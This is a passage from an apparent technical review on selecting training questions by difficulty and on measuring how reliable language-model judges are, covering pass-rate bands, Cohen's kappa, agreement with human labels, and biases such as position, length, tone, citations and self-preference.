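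If all eight are right, the mean is 1, and every reward minus the mean is zero. If all eight are wrong, the mean is 0, and the differences are again zero. The standard deviation is zero too, so software typically adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and every advantage comes out as zero. The student has spent eight answers on the question and learned nothing from the rewards. (Some versions also penalize the student for drifting from its original behaviour, and that penalty still applies.)

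Wan and Chen (2026), in *LONGZERO*, built their sorting rule around this problem. They wanted to improve a model's reasoning over long documents using only material that the model itself writes. The model first invents a set of facts about fictional people and companies, with questions and reference answers. It then expands the facts into eight documents. To sort the questions, Wan and Chen have the model read the documents and answer:

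1. The model answers the question twice, and a rule-based checker compares both answers with the reference.
2. If one answer is right and the other wrong, the question stays.
3. If they agree, the model answers twice more. The question stays if the four answers now include both a right and a wrong one.
4. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the question goes.

The checker accepts an answer that contains the reference as whole words and is at most 128 characters longer, so the model can't succeed by listing many candidates. The training reward uses the same matching rule. Wan and Chen tried the method on two Qwen models, each sorting its own questions:

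| Model | Always right | Mixed, so kept | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 69.3% | 17.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.3% | 13.1% | 18.6% |

The 4-billion-parameter model had to sort about 14,400 questions to obtain 2,560 mixed ones, so most questions went unused. Sorting took roughly 55,000 answers, or 3.8 per question, because the early exit after two answers helps only when a question is mixed.

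The band also has no sharp edges, because a question that the student solves with probability p survives with probability 1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴. In training, Wan and Chen use groups of eight answers, and a group contains both right and wrong answers with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

| Chance of solving the question | Survives sorting | A training group of eight is mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 34% | 57% |
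| 0.50 | 88% | 99% |
| 0.80 | 59% | 83% |
| 0.95 | 19% | 34% |

So sorting with four answers discards about two thirds of the questions that the student solves one time in ten, though more than half of their training groups would have been useful. The table assumes that the student behaves the same way in sorting and in training, but Wan and Chen sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7 for sorting and 1.0 for training. A higher temperature makes answers more varied, so some of the discarded questions would probably have produced mixed groups in training.

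Sampling more answers per question allows a finer choice of difficulty band. For a comparison dataset, Wan and Chen had a much larger model write questions, and each student answered them eight times. A judge graded the answers, and a question was eligible if the student got between one and seven right. For another dataset the limits were one and six, but a different Qwen model answered the questions, so the band did not fit either student exactly.

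A wide band makes sense for GRPO because even a lopsided group provides a good deal of training signal. If four of eight answers are right, every advantage is 1 or −1, and their absolute values add up to 8. If only one is right, its advantage is 2.65 and each of the others has −0.38, for a total of 5.3. A question that the student solves one time in eight therefore provides about two thirds as much signal as one it solves half the time, as long as the group contains a right answer.

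Dropping the questions that the student always fails also removes some defective ones. One of the model's own questions asked when a fictional Enrico Vittori first used a medicine called Soleil Tincture. The reference answer was 1897, but the documents also mention uses in 1890 and 1896. All four of the student's answers gave one of the earlier years, so the question was dropped.

This protection fails when the student sometimes gives the faulty reference answer. In another question, the documents name two founders of a railway company, Demetrios Kostas and Anastasia Kostas, but the reference lists only Demetrios. The student gave each name once, so the question seemed usefully mixed and went into the training set. There, the reward penalizes the student for giving an answer that the documents support. Wan and Chen suggest checking the invented facts for contradictions before writing the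 documents.

### One question, different labels

The table below compares the three approaches on five kinds of question, assuming an accurate judge. The middle column uses one attempt by the student and leaves out the second model that s1 adds.

| How the models do | Score gap | Single verdict | Pass-rate band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student and teacher always right and equally clear | Easy | Easy | Dropped |
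| Both always right, but the student is much terser | Possibly hard | Easy | Dropped |
| Student right half the time, teacher always right | Depends on the attempt | Depends on the attempt | Usually kept |
| Student always wrong, teacher always right | Hard | Hard | Dropped |
| Both always wrong, in similar ways | Easy | Hard | Dropped |

A score gap measures how much better the judge rates the teacher's answer than the student's. The judge considers detail and helpfulness as well as correctness, so a question can be labeled hard because the student's correct answer was brief. When both models fail, the gap is small and the question is labeled easy. That label is misleading, but it does little harm in distillation because the teacher has no correct answer to pass on. Judges may also use the scoring scale differently, so a cutoff chosen for ChatGPT's scores may not suit another judge's.

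A single verdict records whether one attempt reached the reference answer, not whether the teacher model also solved the question. In s1, a question that both Qwen models and Gemini, the teacher, got wrong could still go into the training set with Gemini's faulty solution.

A pass rate is closest to what most people mean by difficulty, and a single verdict is a pass rate from one sample. But a low pass rate doesn't show how far the student is from a solution. A student that makes a small mistake in every attempt scores zero, as does one that can't begin the problem.

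How a project treats questions that the student always fails depends on its training method. In distillation, the student can copy a worked solution that it would never have found, so those questions may be the most valuable. In GRPO, the only examples are the student's own answers, and if none is right, there is nothing to reinforce. A "hard set" borrowed from a distillation project could therefore produce no training signal in GRPO.

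### Difficulty without a judge

Several methods sort examples without a judge. In *Staged Knowledge Distillation Through Least-to-Most Prompting*, Zhang and Liu (2025) have a partly trained student model answer each instruction, then compute the ROUGE-L overlap between its answer and the reference. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. They rank the instructions mainly by this overlap and partly by the training loss, then divide them into four equal subsets from easiest to hardest. Training begins with the easiest subset and adds the next one at each stage.

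This is fast, but it measures wording. If the reference is "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the student writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney", five of the six words match, so the instruction looks easy even though the answer is wrong. If the reference is "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and the student writes "The FBI", no words match, so the instruction looks as hard as possible even though the answer is right. The equal subsets also make difficulty relative. A quarter of the instructions will always be in the hardest group, however good the student becomes, whereas under Lion's rule the hard set can become empty.

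Computing the training loss doesn't require the student to generate an answer. A developer feeds in the question and the reference answer, reads off the probability that the student assigns to each token of the reference, and adds up the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A high total means that the student gave the reference a low probability. This may be only because of the reference's style, a weakness that Shen and colleagues also found in token likelihood. The total also grows with the length of the reference. If the student gives every token a probability of 0.9, a 20-token reference has a loss of 2.1 and a 200-token reference has a loss of 21. Averaging over the tokens removes that effect.

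The model can also predict the difficulty itself. *Your Pretrained Model Tells the Difficulty Itself* (2025) does this for text classification and uses the predicted scores to order the training examples from easy to hard, from hard to easy, or in a mixture.

Muennighoff and colleagues used the length of Gemini's reasoning as their second measure of difficulty, assuming that harder problems need more thinking. This requires no extra computation when the teacher model has already written its solutions. But it measures how long the teacher took, and a student model may struggle with different problems. Kordi and colleagues' results on competition mathematics also give some reason to doubt the assumption.

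Difficulty can also be part of a question's design. Wan and Chen treat it as proportional to the length of the documents, the number of facts that the model must connect, and the number of distractors, which are similar-looking facts that could mislead it. They asked for questions that connect three to five facts, each with two or three distractors. Even so, the smaller of their two models answered more than two thirds of its questions correctly every time. They used the formula only to guide the writing, and sorted the questions by the model's actual answers.

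## How often do judges agree with people and with known answers?

Researchers compare a judge's verdicts either with human preferences or with correct answers. When people say which of two travel blog posts they prefer, there is no answer key, so a judge does well if it picks the same posts they do. But a judge that accepts 398 as the answer to 17 × 24 is wrong even if people agree with it, because the answer is 408.

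Agreement with people and agreement with known answers both matter for sorting. Lion and TAPIR rely on a judge's opinion of how good two answers are, while the s1 filter relies on a judge to tell whether an answer is right.

People often disagree about preferences, so no judge can match all of them. A natural baseline for a judge is how often people agree with each other, but a judge can exceed it by siding with the majority. If 80% of people prefer post A to post B, two people picked at random agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a judge that picks A agrees with a random person 80% of the time.

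When a question has a correct answer, agreement among people matters less. Researchers may still ask people to label the answers, but only to find out which are correct.

### Raw agreement, kappa and test-retest reliability

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It can make a judge look better than it is. If a student is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer agrees with the answer key 90% of the time.

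Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random but kept its own overall rate for each label. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. For the judge that accepts everything, p_o and p_e are both 0.9, so kappa is 0.

*AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents remember what happened during long tasks, such as browsing the web or playing a game. Qwen3-32B judges each answer against a reference. To check this judge, the researchers took 300 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 50 from each of six types of task. At least two people who could see the reference labeled each answer, and a third settled disagreements.

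| | People say correct | People say incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepts** | 190 | 7 | 197 |
| **Judge rejects** | 15 | 88 | 103 |
| **Total** | 205 | 95 | 300 |

The judge and the people agreed on 190 + 88 = 278 answers, or 92.67%. By chance, both would call an answer correct with probability (197/300) × (205/300) = 0.449, and both would call it incorrect with probability (103/300) × (95/300) = 0.109. Before rounding, these add up to 0.557, so

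κ = (0.927 − 0.557) / (1 − 0.557) ≈ 0.83.

The judge's false-accept rate was 7.4% (7/95), and its false-reject rate was 7.3% (15/205). With only 300 answers, the true raw agreement could plausibly be from about 90% to 96%.

Kappa depends on the student as well as the judge, so a kappa measured on one student may not hold for another. If the same judge kept its two error rates but graded a student that was right 95% of the time, raw agreement would still be about 93%, but kappa would fall to 0.53. This is because chance agreement is much higher when most answers are right.

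Test-retest reliability is a judge's agreement with itself when it grades the same items again under the same conditions. A judge can have perfect test-retest reliability and still give wrong verdicts, for example by accepting everything.

### Agreement with people's preferences

The best-known figures on agreement with human preferences come from MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues released in 2023. It has 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two models had answered better. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time. If its verdict changed, the researchers counted it as a tie.

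| | Ties included | Ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| GPT-4 and a person, first question | 66% | 85% |
| Two people, first question | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and a person, follow-up | 66% | 85% |
| Two people, follow-up | 67% | 82% |

GPT-4 agreed with people as often as another person would have. The paper's figure of "over 80% agreement" comes from the right-hand column, which leaves out every comparison where either judge declared a tie. On the first question, this excluded 484 of the 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and a person.

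The published percentages imply that when either GPT-4 or the person declared a tie, the other did too only about a third of the time. Two people agreed on ties no more often, so the problem isn't specific to GPT-4. But the 85% agreement rate covers only the pairs on which both sides had a clear preference.

Leaving out ties can also hide differences between judges. Zheng and colleagues ran a second test on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares anonymous chatbots. GPT-3.5 agreed with people almost as often as GPT-4 when ties were excluded (83% against 87%), but the gap widened when ties were included (54% against 64%). GPT-3.5 gave fewer clear verdicts, so excluding ties removed more of its comparisons.

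GPT-4's agreement with people also rose with the gap in quality between the two models, from about 70% when they were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was much better. This lends some support to TAPIR's cutoff of two points rather than Lion's cutoff of one, since a judge is less likely to be wrong about a larger difference.

Some of the human votes were not firmly held. When people's votes differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them its judgment and asked if it was reasonable. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%. They may have noticed something they had missed or deferred to a fluent explanation.

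### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested much newer judges in *Reliability without Validity*. They compared about 541,000 judgments by 21 models from nine providers with the labels in three benchmarks. In each benchmark, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one.

The MT-Bench evaluation included 2,391 comparisons with expert votes. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding, labeled by which answer is objectively correct. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with an answer its creators chose as better and one they rejected.

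The standard software for RewardBench always shows the correct answer first, so the correct label is always "A". Chance agreement then equals raw agreement, and kappa is 0 for any judge that makes at least one mistake. Norman and colleagues avoided this by shuffling the order of each pair.

The table shows kappa for nine of the judges, with their rank among the 21 in brackets.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
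|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 (7) | 0.606 (9) | 0.879 (5) |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 (8) | 0.309 (18) | 0.745 (18) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.440 (13) | 0.633 (8) | 0.886 (2) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.392 (20) | 0.271 (21) | 0.679 (19) |
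| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.376 (21) | 0.372 (16) | 0.798 (15) |

On MT-Bench, kappa for all 21 judges falls between 0.376 and 0.511. On JudgeBench the range is 0.271 to 0.875, more than four times as wide. Across OpenAI's main models, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, kappa rose from 0.309 to 0.487 to 0.606 on JudgeBench, but only from 0.451 to 0.457 on MT-Bench. The newer models are much better at telling which answer is correct, but this improvement hardly shows in a test of preferences.

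MT-Bench could therefore badly mislead a developer who wants to sort questions by correctness. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth there, but on JudgeBench it agreed with only 66% of the labels, where guessing would get 50%. Of the 21 judges, 11 moved by at least four places between benchmarks.

The paper gives the largest change in rank as 14 places in some passages and 15 in others. In its table of kappas, Llama falls from fifth to twentieth, which is 15 places. The 14 may come from an earlier ranking of 20 judges, because Llama would be nineteenth on JudgeBench without Claude Sonnet 4. That would also explain why the paper places Claude Opus 4.6 in the top three on every benchmark, although the table ranks it fourth on RewardBench.

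The ranks are only moderately reliable. Neighbouring judges on MT-Bench differ in kappa by less than 0.01 on average, so a tiny change can move a judge several places. JudgeBench separates the judges better, but it has only 350 pairs, so the typical sampling error in kappa is about 0.04 for a judge that gets 80% of them right. Chance could easily explain the difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not the difference between either of them and Llama.

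Norman and colleagues also turned off or limited the built-in reasoning of models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to keep the comparison even. A judge that can work through a problem before answering might do better, especially on JudgeBench.

Test-retest reliability was high almost everywhere. Measured by Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for more than two sets of labels, it averaged 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench across 17 judges. The small Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge, with an alpha of 0.979 on JudgeBench, but its kappa against the correct labels there was only 0.289, the third lowest of all. A judge can make the same mistake every time, for instance by favouring an answer because of its position.

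### Why does 85% agreement become a kappa of 0.48?

Norman and colleagues mainly claim that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges discriminate. On MT-Bench, every judge's raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than its kappa. They attribute this gap to chance agreement, and say that a judge with 85% agreement there has a kappa of about 0.48.

Chance agreement can't explain a fall that large. The table shows what the formula gives for a raw agreement of 85%.

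| Labels | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two, equally common | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Three, equally common | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Whatever mix would produce a kappa of 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.48 |

The paper describes MT-Bench's three labels (A, B and tie) as balanced and puts chance agreement at about a third. By its own figures, kappa should be 0.78. When two raters use the labels at the same rates, chance agreement is lowest if the labels are equally common, so the paper is wrong to say that balanced labels raise it.

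Ties probably explain the mismatch between Norman and colleagues' raw agreement and their kappa. Their raw agreement leaves out every comparison that a person called a tie. Their kappa appears to include those comparisons, although they don't say so outright.

In Zheng and colleagues' results, GPT-4's agreement with people on the first question falls from 85% to 66% when ties are included, a drop of 19 points. Correcting for chance agreement of one third takes off another 17 points, giving a kappa of 0.49. GPT-4 isn't one of the 21 judges, but its kappa is well within their range.

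The same calculation for two people, who agreed 63% of the time on the first question and 67% on the follow-up, gives kappas of about 0.45 and 0.50. A kappa of 0.48 on MT-Bench is therefore about what one person achieves against another. This may also explain why 21 very different judges got such similar results. The labels reflect individual votes, and even a better judge can't predict how one person will vote when people disagree. The researchers are right that "85% agreement" is a poor summary, but a low kappa on MT-Bench is weak evidence against a judge.

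JudgeBench and RewardBench have two labels and no human ties, so if the labels are balanced, kappa should be close to 2 × raw agreement − 1. It usually is on RewardBench. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with 93.7% of the labels, for which the formula gives a kappa of 0.874, and the paper reports 0.873.

On JudgeBench, the strongest judges' reported kappas are lower than their raw agreement predicts. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with 96.4% of the labels, which predicts a kappa of 0.93, but its reported kappa is 0.841. Claude Opus 4.6 had slightly lower raw agreement, 95.6%, but a higher kappa, 0.875. Norman and colleagues don't explain this or say how they counted replies with no readable verdict. Gemini's two figures would be consistent if about 5% of its replies were unreadable or declared a tie, and only the kappa calculation counted them as disagreements. The explanation matters for choosing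 between the two judges, because the two measures rank them in opposite orders.

### Matching answers to a reference

Chandak and colleagues tested judges on the task most relevant to sorting, deciding whether a single answer matches a reference.

The researchers took questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many university subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. They removed the answer options, had four models write free-form answers, and used the correct option as the reference. Two of the researchers then independently graded about 800 answers from each benchmark against the references, using web search and calculators. They spent about one minute on each MMLU-Pro answer and about five minutes on each set of four answers to a GPQA-Diamond question.

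Many multiple-choice questions make little sense without their options ("Which of the following is correct?"), and others have several right answers. The researchers therefore kept only the questions that both considered specific enough to have a single answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond.

The language models had to apply a similar standard. An answer matched if it contained at least as much information as the reference, so the answer "Labrador" matched the reference "dog", but not the reverse. Numbers had to be within 1% of the reference.

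On both benchmarks, recent DeepSeek and Llama models agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, came close. Models that judged the answers without a reference, including much larger ones, did clearly worse. When the leading models judged without a reference, more than 80% of their errors were wrong answers that they accepted as correct.

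One MMLU-Pro question shows why the reference answer helps so much. It asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. Google's Gemma 3 used the standard formula for the gas and answered 2.89 J/K. The correct answer is 0, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. A judge given the reference answer only has to compare 2.89 with 0. Without it, the judge has to recognize that "total" includes the surroundings, and it will accept Gemma's answer if it uses the same formula.

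Chandak and colleagues put numbers on this difference using hard problems from the MATH benchmark, where a rule-based checker supplied the correct verdicts. They measured agreement with Scott's pi, which differs from kappa only in averaging the two raters' label rates before computing chance agreement. (For the AMA-Bench table, both measures come to 0.83.)

| Grader | Sees a reference? | Scott's pi |
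|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters | Yes | 0.98 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | Yes | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters | No | 0.72 |

The student got about half of these problems right, so a pi of 0.72 means roughly 86% raw agreement, and 0.98 means about 99%. A tiny model given the reference answer did better than a model almost 400 times its size without it. The rule-based checker can also make mistakes, so these figures measure agreement with the checker and don't directly measure whether the grades are correct.

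The human grades have a similar limitation because the annotators judged whether an answer matched the reference. Many of the questions were outside their expertise, so a wrong reference would mislead them and the judge in the same way. The filtering also removed questions with several valid answers, where matching is least reliable, and left a sample that leans towards science and engineering. Agreement will probably be lower on an unfiltered dataset.

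AMA-Bench's 92.67% may be closer to what such a developer would see. Its answers are open-ended descriptions of events, often a sentence or more, and Zhao and colleagues sampled from every type of task. But their annotators wrote the questions to have clear evidence in the record, so its reference answers are probably better than average.

Zhao and colleagues also compared Qwen3-32B with four other judges on the same 300 answers. It agreed with GPT-5.4 on 92.8% of them, with GPT-5.2 on 91.8%, with a Claude 4.6 model on 88.8% and with DeepSeek-V3.2 on 84.7%. So even with a reference, switching judges could change the verdict on up to about 15% of answers. The human labels are needed to tell which of those changes would be corrections and which would be new mistakes.

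### Essays and other open-ended answers

Judges do much worse when there is no single answer to match. In ai@cam's *AI in University Assessment* (2026), a Cambridge-led team had language models mark undergraduate psychology essays that examiners had already marked. The University of Cambridge reports that 125 students at three British universities wrote the 761 essays, and ThePrint reports that the models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash.

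British universities group marks into bands, usually a first for 70 or more, a 2:1 for 60 to 69, a 2:2 for 50 to 59, and so on. The models' marks fell in the same band as the examiners' for 35% to 63% of essays, depending on the university. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest kappa on JudgeBench, so a judge can be very good at recognizing correct answers and still mark essays unreliably.

Band agreement is a crude measure because it counts a 69 and a 70 as a disagreement but a 60 and a 69 as a match. Like any raw agreement rate, it can also make a judge look better than it is. If 60% of the essays had earned a 2:1, a program that gave every essay a 2:1 would be right 60% of the time.

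The models did make roughly that kind of error. ai@cam (2026) noted in announcing the results that the models often misjudged the best and worst essays. 张 (2026), in *学术评判中，“AI考官”能被委以重任吗*, a Chinese newspaper report on the study, adds that the models marked strong essays down and weak ones up, even when given full marking criteria and the expected spread of marks.

Smith, Shore and Francis tested two versions of ChatGPT on 50 bioscience essays. According to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans*, ChatGPT tended to give weaker essays higher marks than people did, and stronger essays lower marks. In one case, the human and AI marks differed by 40 out of 100.

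A judge that pulls every score towards the middle could distort a sorting rule based on score gaps. It would understate the gap between a strong teacher and a weak student, so a fixed cutoff like Lion's or TAPIR's would put too few instructions in the hard set.

The type of task seems to matter more than the subject. In *Criterion-referenceability determines LLM-as-a-judge validity across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had several leading models mark structured exam questions, essays and scientific plots, all in physics. They concluded that judges are valid to the extent that a marker can check the work against explicit criteria.

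The essay study also found that the models gave the same or similar marks when they regraded an essay. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) examined this combination of stable scores and weak agreement. GPT-2, an old model with only 124 million parameters, wrote 300 answers to 100 questions. Nine people scored each answer from 0 to 100, and two small judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored each one three times without a reference answer.

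| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average score compared with people's | 23.0 points higher | 9.5 points higher |

LLaMA was the more consistent but less accurate judge. Its scores had a correlation of 0.59 with people's scores on factual questions but only 0.03 on mathematics.

Both judges are small and dated, so these numbers are weak evidence about current leading models. The nine people's ratings also had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other, which is surprisingly high for independent opinions on writing and reasoning. But the warning about consistency doesn't depend on the exact figures, since Norman and colleagues found the same problem in Qwen 3 8B.

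Agreement between different judges can mislead in the same way, because the second judge may make the same mistake as the first. In Tiwari's test, the two judges' scores correlated at 0.53 with each other, higher than either did with people's scores. In the essay study, too, the models' marks were much closer to each other than to the examiners'.

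## Which irrelevant features sway a judge?

A student can write "1/2 hour" in one line or in ten, in a cheerful or gloomy tone, and the answer is the same. A judge is biased if an irrelevant feature such as length or tone changes its verdicts more often than chance does.

The standard test is to alter one such feature and ask the judge again. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CALM, a benchmark built on this idea that covers twelve biases. Some tests alter an answer, for example by lengthening it or adding an invented citation. Others alter the instructions, for example by adding that 90% of people prefer one of the answers. CALM reports the robustness rate (RR), the share of verdicts that stay the same.

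### Subtracting chance

A judge may also change its verdict when someone sends it exactly the same prompt again. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore sent every original prompt twice. The consistency rate (CR) is the share of verdicts that survive this repetition. The bias is the excess,

E = (1 − RR) − (1 − CR) = CR − RR.

When the researchers swapped the order of two answers, the open model Qwen3.8-27B changed 15% of its verdicts. It changed 9% when they sent the same prompt again, so swapping the order added 6 percentage points.

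The excess can understate a bias because a chance change can reverse one caused by the feature. Suppose the feature changes 20 of 100 verdicts and chance independently changes 10%. Chance reverses 2 of the 20 changed verdicts, leaving 18, and changes 8 of the other 80. That makes 26 changes, against 10 from repetition alone, so the excess is 16 instead of 20. In general, if the feature changes a share q of verdicts, E = q(2CR − 1). If the judge's verdicts never change by chance, E equals q.

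Lukassen and colleagues used CALM's data to compare two judges from 2024 with five from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Each judge saw two answers to a question and picked the better one. The table gives the excess in verdicts per 100.

| What the researchers changed | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | 2026 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped the two answers | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
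| Padded the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Padded the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Rewrote one answer in an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |
| Added an invented citation to the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 |
| Added an invented citation to the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |
| Claimed that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Credited the worse answer to a famous model | 10 | 6 | 1 to 6 |

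In the padding and tone tests, both answers reach the correct result, and the "worse" one is only less clear and coherent. The tests therefore measure whether padding and tone sway a judge's assessment of writing quality. These features might sway a judge less if it only has to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Position

Position bias was the first problem many researchers noticed. In Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, GPT-4 reversed 25% of its choices between two summaries when their order changed. GPT-3.5 reversed 58% and Llama 2 89%.

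The 2026 judges in the table show almost none of this bias, but Norman and colleagues still found it in some of their 21 judges, which date from 2024 to early 2026. They showed each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from one half. The gap ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. If there are no ties, Qwen 3 8B picks the same position about 69% of the time.

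The studies disagree partly because they tested different models. The two worst judges in the June study, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are small or cheap models from 2025, and the researchers had turned off the built-in reasoning of several others. But some newer and larger models also showed the bias, including GPT-5.4 (0.083) and DeepSeek V3.2 (0.094).

The measures also differ. If a judge favours the first position in ten pairs and the second in ten others, Norman and colleagues' measure is zero because the two preferences cancel out, while the excess includes all twenty changed verdicts. Even when every changed verdict favours the same position, their measure is only half the share of changed verdicts.

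GPT-4o was a judge in both studies, so its results show how much the choice of measure matters. Its excess was 21 points in October, but its position bias in June was only 0.045. In the October data, moving an answer from first place to second reduced its share of GPT-4o's verdicts by about 22 points, which would be about 0.11 on the June measure. The choice of measure therefore explains much of the difference, and the rest probably comes from the questions and the prompt. Lukassen and colleagues gave judges no way to declare a tie, so position could decide close calls.

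Ties may affect the June figures too. Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict on 7.7% of MT-Bench pairs when the two answers were swapped. That could produce a position bias of at most 0.039, but the paper reports 0.057. The difference may arise because a tie counted as a loss for the first position.

Position bias also appears in a new kind of judge, the typed decision model, which gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of these models and found position bias in all of them, with an excess of 8 to 24. The models are tempting for sorting a large dataset because they typically cost 37 times less than the 2026 language-model judges. Asking in both orders and averaging the probabilities removes the position bias by construction but doubles the cost.

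### Length

GPT-3.5 Turbo favored longer answers. It chose the answer designed to be better 86% of the time. That fell to 72% when Lukassen and colleagues padded the worse answer, and rose to 95% when they padded the better one.

The 2026 judges react the other way. Padding the worse answer hardly affects them, since they would have rejected it anyway, but padding the better answer lowered their median accuracy from 97% to 85%. CALM pads only the worse answer, so its test would have missed this. It is debatable whether penalizing padding is an error. Needless words do make an answer slightly worse, but the prompt had told the judges to ignore length.

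Norman and colleagues instead measured the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, and got less than 0.011 for every judge. This is consistent with the padding result, because they used answers as the models had written them, where extra length often brings extra content, while padding adds only words. A judge that gives lower grades for padding and higher grades for useful detail could have a correlation near zero. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone typically moves a correlation by about 0.02, so the ranking of the 21 judges on this measure means very little.

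### Tone, citations, majorities and names

Tone has the largest effect in the October study, and newer judges are no less affected by it. The median accuracy of the 2026 judges fell from 97% to 30% when the better answer was cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. An emotional tone in the worse answer barely changed accuracy. The judges evidently penalize emotional writing, and an angry tone lowered accuracy the most.

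Some of this effect may come from muddled writing. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the emotional versions, and Lukassen and colleagues did not check whether they were as clear as the originals. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026; not the TinyV team) had people check that the rewrites preserved the quality of the answers. In their test, an unfavourable change of tone lowered the scores of a small Llama model by only 0.07 points out of 10. Tone probably matters little for sorting in any case, because student models rarely answer maths problems in an angry tone.

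Citations are more likely to appear in a student's answers. CALM describes authority bias as trusting a citation too much, and GPT-3.5 Turbo showed this bias. The 2026 judges did the opposite and avoided answers with invented citations. Their median accuracy was 67% without citations, 89% when the worse answer had one and 31% when the better answer did. The higher figure doesn't show better judgment, because the judges were reacting to the citation. But some of the citations were implausible, so avoiding them may be sensible. A test with real citations could settle this.

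Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) found what looks like the opposite in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*. They added invented studies and scholarly jargon to wrong answers and left the right answers plain. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right answer 79% of the time and the smaller Gemma 4 26B only 51%, no better than guessing. However, they report accuracy only for the altered answers. The questions come from TruthfulQA, a set built around popular misconceptions, so a judge might have chosen some of the wrong answers even without these additions.

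Claims of majority support and famous names had a modest effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo but have very little on the 2026 judges. The October study's standard for a bias requires the whole 95% confidence interval to be above 5 verdicts per 100, and none of the 2026 judges met it on either test. Notes about the author's identity, such as "female" or "refugee", changed no more verdicts than a neutral note saying that the author was a software engineer.

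### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than their quality justifies. It is hard to measure, since a strong model may prefer its own answers simply because they are better.

Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles, then choose between their own summaries and those of others. The researchers averaged each judge's confidence over both orders of showing the summaries. When they added two judges' preferences for their own summaries over each other's, the total was above 1. For example, if GPT-4 gave its own summaries 0.8 against Llama's, and Llama gave its own 0.5 against GPT-4's, the total would be 1.3. The total would be 1 if the judges agreed, so either at least one overrates its own summaries or the two have different tastes.

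Models may favour their own text because they recognize it. In one study, GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples raised their accuracy above 90%, and their self-preference rose with it. This suggests that recognition causes self-preference, but the training could also have changed the models' preferences directly.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to separate bias from quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25. Each model then judged its own answers against equally good ones, in both orders. The measure of self-preference is

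β = ρ − ρ₀,

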